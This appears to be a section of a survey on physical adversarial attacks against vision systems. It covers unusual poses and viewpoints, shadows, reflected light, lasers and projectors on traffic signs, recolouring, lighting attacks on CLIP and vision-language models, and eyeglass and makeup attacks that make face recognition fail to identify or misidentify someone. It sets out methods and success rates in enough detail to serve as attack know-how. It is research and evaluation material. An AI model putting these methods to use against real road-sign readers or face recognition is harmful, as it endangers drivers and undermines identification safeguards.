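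Alcorn and colleagues also tested other models on 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. However, AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that had misled Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The object detector YOLOv3 provides better evidence of transfer. On the 13 objects it could be expected to recognise, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that had misled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

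Training on unusual poses helped only with familiar objects. After AlexNet trained on such poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from classes it had trained on, the error rate was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what the 30 objects look like from every side, but little about how rotation changes the appearance of objects in general.

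All of these poses were computer-generated, so the team looked for real photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and posed the 3D models to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. The team also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found misclassified frames, but gave no error rate for the videos.

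### Gradients through a renderer

An ordinary renderer gives no gradient with respect to the pose, because a pixel's colour can jump abruptly when the edge of an object crosses it. A differentiable renderer replaces such jumps with smooth transitions, so the attacker can calculate how a slight turn would change the loss. The alternative is to estimate the slope by rendering the scene twice:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h,

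where w is one pose parameter and h is a small step. This is too slow for an attack on thousands of pixels, but cheap for six pose parameters.

Alcorn and colleagues tried both methods in targeted attacks, using the 50 most common wrong labels for each object as targets. Random search produced the target label in 78% of trials, and the two-render estimate in 92%. The differentiable renderer succeeded in only 32% because its gradients were noisy, although its lighting and picture quality also differed from the other trials. The gradient worked better here than for Engstrom and colleagues, probably because each search began from the best of 300 random poses instead of a single one.

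Most attacks that use differentiable rendering don't change the object's pose. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 works on the subject and counted 15 that alter an object's surface colours but only 5 that alter its pose. The colour attacks produce printed patterns, like the one on the turtle that Inception v3 labelled as a rifle.

### Scene changes with a limit on visibility

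Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, also changed the scene instead of the pixels, but their search penalised any visible difference from the original picture. Using the 3D program Blender, they varied 14 parameters covering the lighting and an object's rotation, position and colour. They tested 102 pictures that AlexNet and ResNet-34 had labelled correctly. The search misled AlexNet on 14 of them and ResNet-34 on 6. Changing the pixels directly, with the same number of steps, misled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102.

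They repeated the comparison on a system that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Changing the scene produced a wrong answer in 22 of 100 cases, and changing the pixels did so in 66.

Zeng and colleagues also used a differentiable renderer to change the direction each small patch of an object's surface faces. This misled AlexNet on 89% of pictures, compared with 30% for changes to the lighting and 19% for changes to the material. But the surface directions form a grid as fine as the image, so adjusting them one by one is almost the same as adding noise, and an attacker could hardly do it to a real object.

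These low success rates are consistent with the results of Alcorn and colleagues, who let the object turn by any amount. Zeng and colleagues allowed only turns that barely changed the picture, which is a tight limit because turning an object changes many pixels at once. Their search also followed the local gradient, an approach that did badly on flat rotations, and they accept that a better optimiser might find more errors. Natural changes seem to need a large pixel difference to mislead a classifier.

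They also searched for scene parameters that would reproduce a picture with added noise. This almost always failed. For AlexNet, the reconstructed picture kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and most of the others regained the correct label. Ordinary changes of light and position are therefore unlikely to produce the fine patterns that noise attacks depend on.

### Finding bad viewpoints for real objects

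To attack a classifier with a particular bus, an attacker needs a 3D model of that bus rather than an artist's generic one. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) builds such a model by training a neural radiance field (NeRF) on about 100 photographs of the object. A NeRF is a small network that learns the colour and density at every point in a scene, and can then produce pictures from camera positions that nobody photographed.

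The attacker searches over six numbers, v, for the camera's rotation and position. A person holding a phone cannot match an exact viewpoint, so the search looks for a whole region of bad ones. It chooses a probability distribution p over viewpoints that maximises

E_{v∼p} [ L(R(v), y) ] + λ · H(p),

where R(v) is the picture from viewpoint v and y is the correct label. H is the entropy of p, which grows as the viewpoints spread out, and λ sets how much the spread counts. With λ at zero, the yaw angles had a standard deviation of 4.6°. With λ at 0.01, it was 21.6°, and the viewpoints were still nearly as harmful on average. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, because calculating the exact gradient through the NeRF would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory.

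On 100 computer-modelled objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of pictures from random viewpoints and 89% of pictures from viewpoints drawn from the distribution the search had found. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the figures were 48% and 82%. Nine other networks misclassified between 60% and 90% of pictures from the viewpoints that misled ResNet-50.

The team then photographed eight real objects with a phone, computed a viewpoint meant to mislead the classifier for each, and filmed a video from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for each of seven objects: two warplanes, a pineapple, a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and a French loaf. The planes and the bus were presumably toys, since they stood on a sheet of white paper. ResNet-50 correctly classified every frame of the eighth object, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every angle, which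 fits what Alcorn and colleagues found with balls.

This test used a real camera and real objects, which the team did not alter. However, it covered only eight objects, all against a plain background. In a further test without the paper background, the search also found viewpoints that misled the classifier for a chair, a second keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, but Dong and colleagues show these only as examples.

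ImageNet-V is a test set of 10,000 pictures made from the 100 modelled objects. Of the 40 classifiers tested, most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. Larger networks tended to do better than smaller ones of the same design. The viewpoints in ImageNet-V were chosen to mislead ResNet-50, so the results show how well those viewpoints transfer to other classifiers. A search against the transformer itself would presumably have lowered its score further. Later work, including *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), uses such viewpoints to train classifiers.

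### People and unusual poses

A model's error on an unusual pose is only interesting if a person would recognize the object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on the same pictures. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and in random rotations. For each picture, the person or model chose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%.

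Twenty-four people took the test twice. In one round, half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern then followed each picture to interrupt further processing in the brain. In the other round, they had no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
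| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people found the unusual poses as easy as the upright ones, but after 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the classifiers. People seem to need extra processing after the first glance to recognise a turned object, whereas an ordinary classifier takes the same time on every picture. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, cite an older finding that people need longer to recognise an everyday object the further it is from upright.

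People and the classifiers had similar scores but made different mistakes. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but not on the ones that people got wrong after seeing them for 40 milliseconds. All five classifiers labelled a turned stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people could tell from its overall shape that it wasn't one. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could pass for a lampshade at a glance, but the classifiers recognised it by the pattern on its surface.

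The choice of pictures put the classifiers at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used a separate network, EfficientNet, to pick the poses, and it had mislabelled nearly half of the turned pictures in the test. On the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80% accuracy, still well below the people, who were almost perfect.

EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random rotations, whereas Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of random poses in 2018. Alcorn and colleagues also varied distance and position in the 2018 test, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that classifiers had very probably improved. EfficientNet had trained on 300 million extra pictures, and its training included rotated images. Abbas and Deny doubt that more data is an easy solution, because it would mean collecting a very large number of photographs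 of objects in unusual poses.

### Vision-language models

The two Gemini models did almost as well as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons. A vision-language model receives both answers with the picture and can check each against it, and Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures or on more turned objects. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini's training data may have included images of them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also received both answers but did much worse, so this cannot fully explain Gemini's results. All of these AI models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

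Random rotations are also a milder test than a search for the worst pose. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for misleading poses from a single photograph. Their program cuts out the object, reconstructs it in 3D, turns, moves or resizes it, and uses an image generator to put it back into the scene with suitable shadows. It searches for changes that weaken the match between the picture and its correct description, as measured by the image and text encoders that many vision-language models use.

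Recognition performance fell by 65% to 80% for OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, two open models. GPT-4o's performance at describing the pictures and answering questions about them fell by almost 50%. However, a single photograph does not show the back of an object, so the program has to generate it. Ruan and colleagues found that an unrestricted search often produced distorted shapes, so they added a second network that scores how natural each picture looks. This reduces the distortion, but some errors may still come from a badly drawn object rather than its pose. The team also reproduced some of the poses with real objects.

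Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested other skills that depend on viewpoint. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell how far a whole photograph has been rotated. Leading models reliably recognised upright and upside-down pictures but confused left and right quarter turns. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), people and models estimated how far an object had turned. People chose the exact angle 56.5% of the time, and their wrong answers were usually close, such as 45° for 30°. The models could tell whether the object had turned at all, but then tended to answer 90° whatever the angle.

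A model can name an object correctly without knowing its angle, so these results do not show that a model would mislabel a turned object. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) recovered orientation, with an average error below 3°, from the output of the encoders that turn pictures into numbers for such models. The difficulty with orientation therefore seems to arise later, when the model uses those numbers to answer.

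Changes of viewpoint still reduce performance on practical tasks. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most vision-language models became worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the pictures came from different camera positions, and small and medium-sized models had especially large drops. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moved the camera around a simulated robot, up to 90° to either side. A robot-control model called π0 succeeded in 18.3% of attempts to slide a block and 29.8% of attempts to switch off a lamp when the camera was in positions absent from its training. A method for handling moved cameras raised these rates to 44.5% and 58.0%. The camera positions were evenly spaced, so an attacker who chose the worst one could presumably lower the success rates further.

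## Shadow, light and colour

Changing the light alters how an object looks without moving the object or the camera. A person still recognises a stop sign that is half in shade, but the pixel values in the shaded part may have dropped by 50% or more. As with tilting the camera, the attacker has only a few parameters to vary.

### A triangle of shade

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, looked for shadows that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Their simulated shadow is a plain triangle. A program first converts the picture from red, green and blue to LAB, a colour system that stores lightness (L) separately from colour (A and B). Wherever the triangle overlaps the sign, the program then changes each pixel from

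(L, A, B) to (k·L, A, B),

and it leaves the rest of the picture alone. With k at 1 there is no shadow, and a smaller k gives a darker one.

To check this formula, the team measured 400 photographs of real shadows. On average, L inside the shadow was 0.43 times its value outside. The ratios for A and B were 0.99 and 0.90, so real shadows mostly change lightness, as the formula assumes. The attacker can't choose k, which depends on the sun, the surroundings and the sign's material. The team therefore casts an arbitrary shadow on the sign beforehand and measures how dark it is.

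That leaves six numbers to search, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. Zhong and colleagues tried estimating gradients, but the estimates either vanished or exploded, probably because a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, with nothing in between. They used particle swarm optimisation instead, which works as follows:

1. The program draws a set of random triangles and asks the classifier for its confidence in the correct label under each one.
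2. Every triangle moves its corners partly towards the best position it has found so far and partly towards the best that any triangle has found. The best position is the one with the lowest confidence in the correct label.
3. The program repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit, and then starts again with new triangles, up to five runs in all.

This black-box attack needs only the classifier's confidence scores. The team tested it on the two network designs from the sticker experiments, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, this time trained to about 99% accuracy. They left out test images that were already dark or in shadow. At k = 0.43, the average darkness of real shadows, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images. As the table shows, fainter shadows made the attack succeed less often and raised the average number of tries before a success.

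| k | LISA-CNN, success | LISA-CNN, tries | GTSRB-CNN, success | GTSRB-CNN, tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark) | 100% | 27 | 97.4% | 98 |
| 0.43 (average) | 98.2% | 91 | 90.5% | 127 |
| 0.55 | 93.2% | 169 | 84.3% | 188 |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.7% | 293 | 66.7% | 343 |

If 27 tries are enough on average to find a misleading triangle, such triangles must be common among dark shadows, and some of the shadows that trees and lamp posts cast on signs probably cause the same errors. Shapes with more corners succeeded even more often. Nine-cornered shadows had success rates of 99.6% and 97.6%, but they look less natural and are harder to make.

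### Cardboard in the sun

For a real sign, the search has to allow for a moving camera. Zhong and colleagues used a form of expectation over transformation, averaging the classifier's confidence over the original picture and ten altered copies that varied in the shadow coefficient k and other properties. They also wanted the same wrong label in every frame, because a car could ignore scattered errors by choosing the most common label across frames. Once the search had found a wrong label, a second search moved the triangular shadow to raise the classifier's confidence in that label.

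The team then used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on a US 25 mph sign and filmed the sign as the camera approached. LISA-CNN misread the sign in all 220 frames, 211 of them as "speed limit 35". This is better evidence than the results on image files because the sign, shadow and camera were all real. But the result comes from one video of one sign, and the team drew a box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test did not cover detecting the sign. Signs for 25 and 35 mph also differ by only one digit, so confusing them is a small mistake.

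In a dark stairwell, the team used a flashlight instead of sunlight and filmed 100 frames of each of four speed limit signs. The classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames. The most common wrong label was given to 71% of the frames for one sign and as many as 93% for another.

Because the sun moves, a fixed piece of cardboard casts its shadow in the right place only briefly. Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an attacker could time the error for the morning rush hour. They simulated the attack on eight German speed limit signs, with the cardboard one metre in front of each sign and the attack set for 8:30 a.m. The errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. One 30 km/h sign was classified as 80 for two minutes and then as 20 for 45 seconds, before being classified correctly again. To make the effect last longer, an attacker would have to keep moving the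 cardboard.

The method needs a single strong light source, because the shadow is too faint in poor light or under several lamps. An attacker also can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives, probably because a shadow can change a picture in so few ways. The search reached "speed limit 35" without being directed to it, and the second stage only made that error more stable.

### Training with random shadows

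Adversarial training would take too long because it requires running the whole search on every training image in every round. Zhong and colleagues instead darkened a random triangle in each training image by a random amount. They then repeated the attack on image files with k set to 0.43.

| Network | Attacks that failed | Average tries per success | Accuracy without shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, ordinary training | 1.73% | 91 | 99.63% |
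| LISA-CNN, random shadows | 40.93% | 850 | 99.56% |
| GTSRB-CNN, ordinary training | 9.53% | 127 | 99.00% |
| GTSRB-CNN, random shadows | 25.57% | 465 | 98.91% |

Training on random shadows barely reduces accuracy and makes the attacker's search several times longer. The protection is only partial, since the attack still succeeds on 59% of the LISA images and 74% of the GTSRB images. Most of the random shadows used in training are harmless, while the attacker searches for the worst one. Engstrom and colleagues found something similar with rotation, where training on the worst of ten random settings worked better than training on a single random setting.

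### Mirrors, lasers and projectors

An attacker can also add light. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto the target. A sheet of coloured plastic in front of the mirror set the colour, and a hole cut in paper set the shape. Their search, which also uses a particle swarm, places a circle on the picture, picks points on the circle as the corners of a shape, and fills the shape with a partly transparent colour.

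In simulation, coloured shapes of light changed the label of 97% to nearly 100% of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, depending on the shape and on which of six networks was attacked. Hexagons found for one network also misled the other five in 44% to 64% of cases. However, the simulation can replace up to 70% of the original colour, so a dark shape can darken a white wall, which real light can't do because it only adds brightness.

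For the physical test, the team limited the search to eight colours. The light a plastic sheet reflects is not the same colour as the sheet, so they measured the reflected colour and used that. They lit printed copies of six pictures and took 48 photographs with each light source from two metres away. ResNet-50, the network used in the search, misclassified 81.25% of the photographs taken in sunlight and 87.5% of those lit by a flashlight. Two other networks had the same error rates. Wang and colleagues expect the method to fail in fog and rain. *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, an earlier reflected-light attack, is meant for dim conditions, where shadows don't work.

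Duan, Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, used handheld laser pointers. Their simulation adds a coloured stripe to the picture,

x + l(θ),

where θ holds the beam's wavelength, angle, position, width and brightness. Mathematically this is added noise, but the attacker has five numbers to set instead of one for every pixel value. The search makes small random changes to θ and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence. With up to 200 fresh starts, it misled ResNet-50 on 95.1% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With only one start, the figure was 72.8%.

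With real lasers, the attack worked every time on a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, and 77.43% of the time on a stop sign outdoors. Duan and colleagues say it works poorly when the scene is moving, which is a serious limitation on a road. They also trained a classifier on images with random beams added, which cut the attack's success rate on digital images from 95.1% to 77.2% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures.

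The wrong labels often make some sense. One classifier labelled a king snake "corn" when a yellow beam lay across it, and the scales look a little like kernels. In other pictures the classifier seemed to treat the beam as an object. Yellow and orange beams raised the share of pictures with "candle" among the five most likely labels from 0.19% to 6.21%.

A projector gives the attacker much more freedom, because it can light each part of an object differently. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, computed patterns much like added noise and projected them onto real objects. The difficulty is that the camera doesn't record the colours that the computer sends. For each pixel, the recorded colour is

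g = V·M(f) + b,

where f is the colour sent to the projector and M describes how the projector turns it into brightness. V is a 3 × 3 matrix for how the surface and camera mix red, green and blue at that point, and b is the background light. The team estimated all of these from six photographs of the scene. The search then considered only patterns that the projector could actually produce.

The team tried to make classifiers assign four chosen labels to each of four objects, and 31 of the 64 attempts worked. Success depended more on the object's surface than on the network or the norm. Of the 16 attempts on each object, all worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The projector can do little to change how shiny surfaces and very bright colours appear to the camera. In an outdoor demonstration, the projector made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a 30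 speed limit sign.

The physical results are hard to compare directly, because the objects, networks and aims all differed:

| Change | Equipment | Real-world test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | Cardboard | One speed limit sign, 220 video frames | 100% |
| Reflected sunlight (Wang and colleagues) | Mirror, coloured plastic, cut paper | Six printed pictures, 48 photographs | 81.25% |
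| Laser beam (Duan and colleagues) | Laser pointer | Stop sign outdoors | 77.43% |
| Projected pattern (Gnanasambandam and colleagues) | Projector, camera, computer | Four objects, 64 targeted attempts | 48% |

### How much the search adds

When a classifier fails under a carefully chosen light, the cause may just be that the scene is brighter than usual. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, tested this with a small network and ten toy figures, one for each CIFAR-10 class. They compared room light with three kinds of projected light: plain white, white with a coloured square in a random place, and white with a square whose place and colour they chose by search.

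For the toy plane, the network's average confidence in "airplane" fell from 100% in room light to 15% under plain white light, 11% with the random square and 13% with the chosen one. For the toy cat, confidence fell from 99% to 1% under plain white light. Six of the ten toys were affected to some degree, while the car, bird, horse and ship stayed at almost exactly 100%. The extra light caused nearly all of the loss in confidence, and the search added almost nothing for most of the toys.

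Duan and colleagues also tested a yellow beam in one fixed position, without any search, and it had a success rate of 58.9% on ImageNet pictures. The search clearly helps, since it raises the rate to 95.1%, but the fixed beam alone achieves more than half of that. The success rate of a light attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for a similar, unoptimised light.

### Which of these look ordinary

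Drivers see shadows on signs every day. A white patch of sunlight reflected from a window is less common but wouldn't puzzle anyone, whereas a sharp-edged purple hexagon or a laser beam would. Duan and colleagues concede that their beam may look less stealthy than a well-disguised sticker. They rely on speed instead, since the attacker can switch the beam on just before the camera takes the picture. Gnanasambandam and colleagues write that "the short answer is no" when they consider whether a projected pattern could go unnoticed, because the projector and the surface would wipe out a faint pattern. Their method is best understood as a printed pattern made with light instead of ink.

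Simulated shadows are less convincing, and in the human ratings collected by Irshad and colleagues they scored even lower than laser beams. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the naturalness of everyday photographs on a four-point scale. Unaltered photographs averaged 3.65, and those with an added triangle of shade averaged between 1.78 and 2.11. GPT-4o's ratings are weak evidence about people, but they agree with the human ratings. A real shadow on a sign may well look normal, though neither test measured this. However, a driver could hardly miss the cardboard hanging a metre in front of the sign.

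### Changing every colour at once

Some attacks recolour the whole picture. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift works in a colour system with hue (H), saturation (S) and brightness (V), all between 0 and 1. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so it starts again at 0 after reaching 1. The new values are

H′ = (H + δH) mod 1, S′ = S + δS (cut off at 0 and 1), V′ = V,

with the same δH and δS for every pixel. The first attempt changes only the hue, and each later attempt allows a slightly larger change in saturation, so the program tends to find a mild one. For more than 14% of the CIFAR-10 images, the first attempt was enough.

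Training against added noise gave no protection. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist noise fell from 87.3% accuracy to 8.4% under attack. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, though accuracy on unaltered images was 89.9%, a few points below the ordinary network's.

Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack by pointing out that people name objects by shape more than by colour. That explains why a person can still recognise a blue frog, but it doesn't mean the frog looks ordinary. The colour shift is also hard to reproduce in front of a camera. A coloured lamp can make a whole scene redder, but it can't turn red things green and green things blue at the same time.

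Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, object that people can easily tell such images from normal ones. They tried to keep the colours believable with a network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The network fills in a picture's colours from its lightness and a few hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen points. The attack keeps the lightness fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier returns the label the attacker wants.

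An umbrella can be almost any colour, but a road is nearly always grey. The colouring network's uncertainty indicates how much an object's colour can vary, so the attack starts with 50 hints that hold the true colours where the network is most certain. It can then make its larger changes elsewhere.

This white-box attack made each of three ImageNet classifiers give the chosen label for more than 99% of pictures. The recoloured pictures transferred to another of the three in 18% to 31% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for two standard noise attacks. In user studies, people found the pictures more natural than those from other attacks, though larger colour changes looked slightly less realistic.

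When the team let the attack alter the colouring network itself, the colours became unrealistic but the errors became more informative. In one picture, the road turned from grey to blue and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish. Photographs of tench often include blue water, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate the colour with the fish. Such an attack would be hard to carry out on a real street because the attacker would have to repaint the road.

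### Lighting and vision-language models

Most of these attacks targeted ordinary image classifiers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have turned to vision-language models, starting with CLIP. CLIP converts a picture and each possible description into a list of numbers, then picks the description whose numbers best match the picture's. The user can supply any labels, so CLIP works as a classifier without special training.

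Liu and colleagues relit whole photographs. Their attack places three imaginary lamps in the picture, each with a position, a brightness I and a radius r. The light at point z is

F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − cᵢ‖² / 2rᵢ²),

where cᵢ is the position of lamp i, so each lamp is brightest at its centre and fades smoothly. An image generator called IC-Light then redraws the photograph under this lighting. The search tries 20 arrangements of lamps at a time, for up to 200 rounds, and moves towards those that most reduce CLIP's confidence in the right label. It also penalises large visible differences from the original.

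In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models with a small patch of light that an attacker could make with a flashlight. The patch is a coloured triangle described by nine numbers: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 50 triangles, combines the most harmful ones, makes random changes and repeats this for up to 200 generations. It favours triangles that lower the model's confidence in the right label and spread the rest of that confidence over many wrong labels.

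Both studies used the same 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels. The table shows the accuracy of four versions of CLIP on image files. The natural-light attack is an earlier method designed for traffic signs.

| Change | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural-light attack | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
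| Triangular shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relighting, random lamps | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Relighting, searched lamps | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

The shadow attack that had misled LISA-CNN on 98% of signs lowered these models' accuracy by only 3 to 16 points. These models are much larger networks, and the 80 labels, such as "banana" and "bed", are easier to tell apart than two speed limits. Random lamps lowered accuracy more than the searched shadow did on every model. For OpenCLIP, the lamps account for about half of the total loss from relighting, although some of that half may come from the image generator's mistakes rather than the light.

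The coloured triangle was by far the most effective. A size limit keeps it to about 5% of a square picture, but that is enough to cover much of a small object. It is also half opaque and can be any colour, so the simulated triangle may hide details that a real beam would only tint. *Light as Deception*, another study from 2025, uses GPT to choose the starting light for its search, but it also adds computed changes to the image that supplies the lighting, so the attack isn't purely natural.

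The altered pictures also misled models that answer questions in words. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions about the unaltered photographs correctly, 43% after relighting and 26% with the coloured triangle. For one version of BLIP-2, the figures were 63%, 38% and 6%. With the triangle, one model counted about 100 bears instead of three. The attacker computed the attacks against image encoders like the ones inside these models, and so needed no access to the part that writes the answers. All of the models are open, have at most 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

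Zhao and colleagues also tested the triangle on real objects, using a flashlight, a coloured sheet and a paper template. They filmed each object for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. The researchers report success rates for individual videos and show examples in which a model classified a backpack as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest model to mislead on image files, where its accuracy was 11%, but among the harder ones to mislead with a real flashlight.

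## Glasses, makeup and other changes to a face

Someone who wants to mislead a face recognition system can make common changes to their appearance, such as putting on glasses, wearing makeup or dyeing their hair, and let a computer choose the details. As with traffic signs, some of these attacks need a printed pattern and others use only ordinary materials.

Some face recognition systems are classifiers with one label per person. Many others use a network e that turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They treat two photographs x and x′ as the same person if

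e(x)·e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖) > τ.

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. An attacker may want to avoid recognition (dodging) or to be recognized as a particular other person (impersonation).

### Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first added faint noise to whole faces in image files. The noise always misled the classifier, and changed the pixels by only 1.7 out of 255 on average. But printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, far more than the noise did. The team therefore switched to thick-rimmed glasses, which cover about 6.5% of the picture but can have strong colours.

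For impersonation, their program looks for colours δ on the frames that minimise

Σ_{x∈X} L(x + δ, y\*) + κ₁·TV(δ) + κ₂·NPS(δ).

X is a set of photographs of the wearer, and y\* is the person to impersonate. NPS is again the non-printability score. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √[(δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})²].

A low value means smooth patches of colour, which look more natural and which a camera records more accurately. κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. The program also moves and tilts the frames slightly at each step, because glasses shift when people wear them. For dodging, it raises the loss for the wearer's own label instead. The team printed the result on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames.

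Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test a white-box attack on two networks that could recognise their faces, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. The last column includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence passed a threshold that an operator might set to keep out impostors.

| Wearer | People known to network | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
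|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked more reliably than impersonation, as expected of an untargeted attack. The exception was Wearer C, who never fooled the 10-person network with the normal frames. His 80% in the table comes from a larger pair that covered 10% of the picture. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network probably associated glasses with him.

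The test was easy in some respects, because the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room with no outside windows and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues give no results for the same people in plain frames, so the table does not separate the effect of the computed colours from that of wearing thick glasses. This matters because glasses with random colours worked immediately on several images when they tried dodging Face++, a commercial recognition service. Impersonating four chosen people on Face++ took an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair, but the glasses were added to image files rather than worn.

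Glasses are ordinary, but these carry a printed pattern that other people might well notice. Sharif and colleagues accept that only a study with human observers could settle whether they would, and left that for later. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later designed frames with an image generator in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018).

### Makeup in everyday colours

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues point out that airport staff may ask people to take off hats and glasses. Their attack uses only makeup, such as lipstick, eyeshadow, blush and contouring, in everyday colours. They use a computer only to work out where the makeup should go.

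To find the parts of a face that matter most, the method compares the attacker's photograph x with another photograph of the attacker, x⁺, and one of a stranger, x⁻. It computes the gradient of

max(0, ‖e(x) − e(x⁻)‖² − ‖e(x) − e(x⁺)‖² + 0.8).

Lowering this value moves the face's embedding towards the stranger's and away from the attacker's own. A large gradient at a pixel means a small change there would have a strong effect, so plotting the gradient over the face gives a heatmap of influential regions, such as the nose or cheeks. Someone then uses a virtual makeup program to add makeup to the most influential region. If the network still recognises the face, the method computes a new heatmap and repeats the step. It stops as soon as recognition fails, which keeps the makeup light.

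The team used one network, FaceNet, to compute the makeup and tested it on another, ArcFace, so the attack had to transfer from one to the other. A makeup artist copied each design onto the participant's face. Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked along a corridor past two cameras three times, once with no makeup, once with random makeup and once with the computed makeup.

Of the frames in which the system found a face, ArcFace recognised participants in 47.57% when they wore no makeup, 33.73% when they wore random makeup and 1.22% when they wore the chosen makeup. The results for men and women were similar. The random makeup was slightly stronger on average, as measured by colourfulness, so the amount of makeup does not explain the difference. The search contributed much more here than in Nichols and Jasper's projector test, where plain white light produced nearly all of the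 effect.

The effects of random makeup varied widely. One woman's recognition rate fell from 35% to 4%, while another's rose from 50% to 54%. The conditions made recognition difficult even without makeup, and the system missed the participants in more than half of the frames. It could still catch people at that rate because it needed only several recognised frames to raise an alert, but a small further loss of similarity may have pushed many frames below the threshold.

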